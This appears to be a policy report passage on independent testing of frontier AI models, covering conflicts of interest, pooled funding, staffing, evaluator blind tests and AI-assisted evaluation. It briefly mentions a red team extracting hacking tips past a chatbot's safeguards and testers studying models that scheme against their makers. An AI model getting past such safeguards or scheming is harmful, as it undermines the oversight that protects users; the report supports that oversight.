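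Some members of Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which makes testing tools, want to use the tools on their own products. In the foundation's *What our general members say*, one member expects the tools to lower the time and cost of getting to market. Members who think this way would have little reason to ask for harder tests.

The problem could also arise on a smaller scale. Suppose a regional AI hub has €20 million a year, invests in 30 start-ups and employs six people to test their products. The government judges the hub by how many of its start-ups find customers. The testers discover that one start-up's medical chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses. The director who decides whether to renew the testers' contracts would also have to explain why a promising investment failed.

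The start-up in this example pays the testers nothing, owns no part of the testing unit and has offered nobody a job. The hub controls both the start-up and the testers, but AEF-1's rule on control would not catch the problem because the start-up itself does not control the testers. Two hubs could solve most of the problem by testing each other's start-ups, provided they were not competing for the same government money and did not trade favourable reports.

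### What each remedy would cut

| Remedy | Tie it cuts | Ties it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | None, but readers can allow for the ties they know about | All of them, including any that the tester keeps confidential |
| Recusal | One person's shares, job offer or past employment | The organisation's need for fees, credits and access |
| Cooling-off period | Recent jobs at the company, and jobs there soon after the test | Shares, friendships and the hope of a job later |
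| Ban on selling advice | Consulting fees | Testing fees, free advice and access |
| Pooled fund | The company's power to choose and pay its tester | Access, job offers and donors' shares |
| State funding | Fees and donations | Access, and the government's interest in its own AI industry |

Disclosing conflicts of interest is easy, and every tester should do it, but it can backfire. In experiments published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice than those who did not, and that the people they advised did not discount that advice enough. Disclosure works better when it leads to further action, such as removing the person with the conflict from the team.

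Recusal would have dealt with the conflict of interest of the METR evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job. Recusal is harder for a tester with three staff and only one biologist. If the biologist has a conflict, such a tester could follow the heart associations' rule and let the biologist explain the evidence while someone else decides what to conclude from it.

A cooling-off period would have kept Cunningham off assessments of OpenAI for a while, but it would not deal with the conflict of interest that shares create. Former employees of AI companies usually cannot sell their shares until some time after they leave, according to a proposal in Tech Policy Press. A year away would therefore do little to make someone independent if their savings still depended on their old employer. Testers should also bar staff from assessing a company until they have sold their shares in it.

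A ban on selling advice would address part of the problem with Accenture. It would not apply to METR, which has advised AI companies on their safety policies without ever charging them, and whose early ideas influenced many of those policies. A tester that helped to design a company's policy may be slow to notice its flaws, even if its advice was free. Forbidding all advice would be a mistake, since companies need help from people who understand the risks. A narrower rule could stop testers from assessing any policy they helped to write.

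Pooled funds would change the most, and the two main proposals for them work differently. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie's proposal in Tech Policy Press is voluntary. Companies would contribute about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at $10 million to $50 million for each leading company in 2025. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the testers, and would rotate those who work with a single company. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel through which testers can report interference. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, should start the fund, which would give the companies a lot of influence over its first rules.

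Kalkar and colleagues would make developers' payments for AI testing compulsory, like the fees American drug makers pay towards government review of their products. They point to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the Board for six years, but the Board still relies on Meta to add money. A voluntary fund for AI testing would have the same weakness.

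Under this plan, the body that approves testers would house a separately governed fund administrator, and neither companies nor testers would help run it. Testers would bid by submitting an evaluation plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. A company could object to a tester because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it could not choose the replacement. The fund would pay testers as they completed agreed stages of the work. They would not earn more for finding more failures, because that would tempt them to exaggerate. Part of the money would be reserved for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original tester could veto that spending.

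This is a better design than the voluntary fund, but testers would depend on one payer instead of many, and a tester that fell out with the administrator could lose most of its income. Separate governance would help only if the body that licenses testers could not also quietly punish the same tester. Developers would still control access unless a law gave assigned testers a right to it. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or support evaluation, and might gain from a compulsory fund, as METR and Apollo might.

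A fully state-funded testing institute does not depend on company fees or private donors, but its government may want the country's own AI companies to succeed. Parliament or Congress could reduce the pressure this puts on the institute by setting its budget for several years at a time and letting it publish without a minister's approval. Ministers would still appoint its leaders and could still want favourable results for a company that had promised to build data centres. An institute in a country with no leading developer of its own could rerun some of the tests. It would have less reason to favour either American or Chinese models, although it might have trouble getting access to them.

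## Who does the testing: staff numbers, skills and shortages

A testing body with secure funding and no ties to developers would still have to compete with AI companies for staff. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, strategy and operations. Staff below the senior leaders could earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and many had turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

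### Budgets and pay

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, put AISI's budget at about £66 million a year and the US federal testing centre's at $10 million. The table compares these budgets with the money available to other testers and with the spending that would make a company a "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act.

| Organisation | Money | Date of figure | Rough amount per year |
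|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million a year | September 2026 | $88 million |
| US federal testing centre | $10 million a year | September 2026 | $10 million |
| METR | $71 million pledged by donors | August 2026 | Unclear, since the money may take years to arrive |
| Irregular | $80 million from investors | September 2025 | A single funding round |
| Anthropic and Accenture's embedded evaluation | At least $1 billion over five years | September 2026 | $200 million or more |
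| Smallest "very large" developer | $10 billion on AI over three years | July 2026 | $3.3 billion |

AISI's yearly budget is less than 3 per cent of what that developer would spend in an average year, and the American centre's is 0.3 per cent. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so testers do not need to match the companies' spending. But $10 million would employ only about 50 people at AISI's top rate of pay, with nothing left for computing.

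Money is not AISI's main difficulty. Paying 100 technical staff the top rate would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of its budget, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that AISI would get another £120 million. More money will not help much if too few suitable people apply. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reported that the same national budget included £40 million for a new unit to investigate rogue AI agents, which will probably try to hire many of the same specialists.

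AISI can pay £145,000 only by adding a special allowance to the normal salary. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, an undated copy of an AISI advert on IT Jobs Watch, lists a base salary of £68,770 and a technical allowance of £76,230 at the top grade. More than half of that pay therefore depends on officials continuing to make an exception for scarce skills. The job also requires a security clearance, for which applicants need at least two years' residence in the UK, so a specialist who had just moved from California would have to wait.

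Salary figures also leave out shares. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The Star reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Testers are right to make staff sell such shares, but the rule costs the most for people who have worked at AI companies, and testers most need their experience.

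METR's November 2025 progress report gives no headcount. The number of staff that METR and Apollo Research have assigned to particular engagements is a better guide to how much work they can take on.

### The team one evaluation needs

Suppose a testing body has eight weeks to find out whether a new model could help a novice break into a company's network, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop it. A reasonable division of the work might be:

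| Role | Work | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | Build and repair the tasks and harness, run the model | 16 |
| Cybersecurity experts | Choose realistic attacks, try to get past safeguards, judge what the results mean | 10 |
| Interviewer and records reader | Question the developer's staff, compare their answers with documents | 6 |
| Security engineer | Isolate the sandbox, watch test runs, protect confidential material | 4 |
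| Programme manager | Arrange access, keep to the timetable | 4 |
| Statistician | Decide how many runs to do, calculate the margins of error | 3 |
| Reviewer who did not run the test | Check whether the evidence supports the report | 2 |
| **Total** | | **45** |

The total is between five and six people throughout the eight weeks. These figures are a rough guide, and a trial with human novices would need many more people. One person can fill two of these roles, but the reviewer has to stay out of the rest of the work. For a biology test, the team would need to replace its cybersecurity experts, but most of the others could stay.

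The AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits separately for several of these jobs. In summer 2026 it advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* and a *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*. It has also advertised for a security engineer (*Frontier Research Engineer, Security*). A nonprofit with a handful of staff would have to combine these jobs or leave some undone.

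The published engagements vary widely in size. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to examine its monitoring, which is about 6 person-weeks if both worked full time. Three investigators spent six days on the Hugging Face breach, which is less than 4 person-weeks, not counting the write-up. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, or roughly 100 person-weeks. That is about two years' work for one person, or around £290,000 in salary at AISI's top rate.

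Apollo's agreement covers one broad question at one company. Keeping a team of six on one such question at each of the six companies that signed the September accord would take 36 people all year. If four questions each needed teams of that size, they would take 144 people, more than AISI's roughly 100 employees. Some questions need fewer people, and staff could move between companies, but the few dozen organisations that do this work would still find it hard to supply so many.

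A larger team cannot fully make up for a short deadline. Six people working for SecureBio's four days would provide 24 person-days, but the statistician cannot analyse runs that have not finished, and the engineers cannot repair a task until someone notices it is broken. Developers who offer only a few days of access therefore waste some of the time of testing staff, who are scarce.

### What practitioners say about skills

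Lara Groves, Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen interviewed at least 14 practitioners and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025). Interviewees thought three kinds of knowledge were essential: technical skill, especially in data science and statistics; an understanding of law and policy; and an understanding of how companies manage risk. They doubted that one person could be deeply expert in all three and preferred mixed teams to generalists. They disagreed about which activities count as AI assurance, the broad field of checking whether AI systems and the claims about them are trustworthy.

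Most AI assurance work is very different from testing frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites an estimate that more than 500 companies in the UK sold AI assurance goods or services, about 80 of them specialists. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the number of jobs at 12,500, but that is a poor measure of how many people could test a frontier model. Someone who is very good at checking hiring software for bias may still not know how to get a model's best performance on a hacking task.

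Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They also want the institute to help British firms become trusted testers and to set requirements for government buyers. Training other testers would ease the shortage in time, but the people best able to train them now run the tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect that shifting away from testing before release would free some capacity, but AISI would then give up some of the work that few others can do.

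The Virginia General Assembly ordered a study of whether the state should license independent verification organisations. Smith, McKenzie and Jones wrote the report on their 2026 survey for the commission in charge of that study. According to Kalkar and colleagues, respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. Respondents also rated a mixture of verification organisations and other kinds of oversight at least as highly as verification organisations alone for catching real harms. Kalkar and colleagues do not give the sample size, so the ranking deserves only modest weight. It also concerns what makes people trust a verifier, which may differ from what makes a verifier accurate.

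Technical skill affects accuracy, though. The Star reported that AISI's team for attacking safeguards got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A less skilled team might have given up after a day and reported that the safeguards held, and readers could not easily have told that the testers lacked skill.

Smith, McKenzie and Jones write that some evaluations need more than technical expertise. They also need people who know the place or community where a system will be used, as when Kenya's institute wrote fraud tasks about a local payment service. Adan and colleagues cite a 2025 mapping by Reuel and others, which found that people and organisations from the Global South were consistently underrepresented among the evaluators of AI's effects on society.

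### A small pool with a shared outlook

Kalkar and colleagues base their description of the small pool of evaluators on work by Groves, Winecoff and Bogen. They also quote a September 2026 analysis by Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. The analysis describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company employees, who often know the same people and belong to "similar schools of thought" about AI risk. This risks a monoculture in which testers and developers overlook the same things. Bogen co-wrote both works, so they are not fully independent evidence.

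Testers with no shares, fees or job offers to declare can still be biased if they think like the developers. If both groups think the main danger is a model that schemes against its makers, testers may spend months on scheming and little time on how a released product treats vulnerable users. Both could also have the same mistaken idea of how an attack would unfold, and so agree that a test based on it was good. Staff moves between companies and testing bodies reinforce this shared outlook, but friends who never change jobs can think alike too.

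One argument for hiring from the leading labs is that few people elsewhere have the skills to test their models. AISI's leaders include people who previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and The Star reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. CEPA, a think tank, argues that hiring from these labs also helped AISI win the companies' trust. Testers who had never worked with frontier models would probably have found less, and might not have been given access.

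The reply applies most strongly to the people who run and probe the models. A statistician can come from medical trials, an interviewer from accident investigation and a security engineer from banking. Biologists who know how laboratories handle dangerous organisms need not have worked for an AI company either. The reviewer most needs a different outlook, because somebody has to ask why the team chose those tests. The two weeks of an outsider's time in the table above would be a small commitment and would help protect against a shared blind spot, provided that the reviewer could see the evidence and publish a disagreement.

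People can also learn the scarcer skills outside the companies. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, was 25 in May 2026. After attending Harvard, he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His career alone doesn't show that the pool of skilled testers can grow quickly, but AISI built its staff from nothing in less than three years. Kalkar and colleagues want governments to pay for training and to let specialist testers work together under one lead organisation that remains accountable. Such consortia would let a small group contribute a rare skill without hiring a whole team.

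### Blind tests of individual evaluators

A tester's CV shows where they have worked but is little evidence of how often they miss a mistake. Forensic laboratories can check this with blind tests. Quality staff disguise a sample with a known answer, such as a fingerprint from an identified person, as a real case and send it through the normal channels. The result reflects the analyst's everyday work, whereas in an ordinary proficiency test the analyst knows it is a test and may take extra care.

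The Houston Forensic Science Center began sending its analysts test cases disguised as real ones in 2015. By the end of 2018 they had completed about 900 and recognised only about 50 as tests. The method therefore works in practice, although somebody has to produce convincing evidence and paperwork for the tests.

A testing body could do the same without involving a developer. Its quality manager could slip a transcript with a hidden rule violation into the pile an evaluator was reading, or break one task in a suite and see whether anyone reported it. The manager would have to remove the planted material before it affected a real finding. If an evaluator caught 16 of 20 planted faults, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 58 to 92 per cent, so the manager could identify a very careless reader but could not rank good ones. Several testing bodies could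 share the planted material and combine their results to find out which faults people usually miss.

Like other spot checks, these tests would not reveal a badly chosen question, so outside reviewers would still have to judge the plan.

Kalkar and colleagues would make blind tests part of a professional certificate that evaluators would have to renew, and suggest following the example of a privacy qualification that lasts two years. They note that leading companies release a model about every two months on average, so a company could release about a dozen between renewals. Shorter and more frequent checks would suit the field better than a single exam. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* describes a British consortium that is still weighing certification against a simple register. Practitioners told the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers that certificates would not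 solve every problem.

### Whether AI can fill the gap

AI can already do some of the work in the table. Models can write task code, run tests overnight and read far more transcripts than a person could. But the agents that analysed the Hugging Face breach made mistakes that people missed for some time. If AI halved the work of the engineers and the records reader, the 45 person-weeks would fall to 34, though staff would need some of the saved time to check the AI's output.

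Judgement is harder to hand over to models. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model matched the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing.

With only 92 pairs, the best model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. These results show no sign of the improvement that models have made in coding and hacking. They do not establish that newer models have worse judgement, because a gap of 10 points between two models could arise by luck about one time in six.

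Choosing between research proposals is similar to deciding which tests are worth running, but not the same, so a model could do badly on *TASTE* and still be good at spotting a broken hacking task. The experts' labels are also opinions, and if AI safety experts share an outlook, a model could lose marks for disagreeing with them when it was right. Judging by the human figure, people disagree with the labels almost a quarter of the time, which is a reason to have more than one reviewer and to be cautious about the models.

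For now, a short-staffed tester should use AI for the engineering and the first reading of records, and spend the time saved on hazard experts and outside review. The tester will be able to do more, but may not close the gap with the developers, who can use the same tools as well as their own stronger, unreleased models. Each new model also brings more work for the testers.
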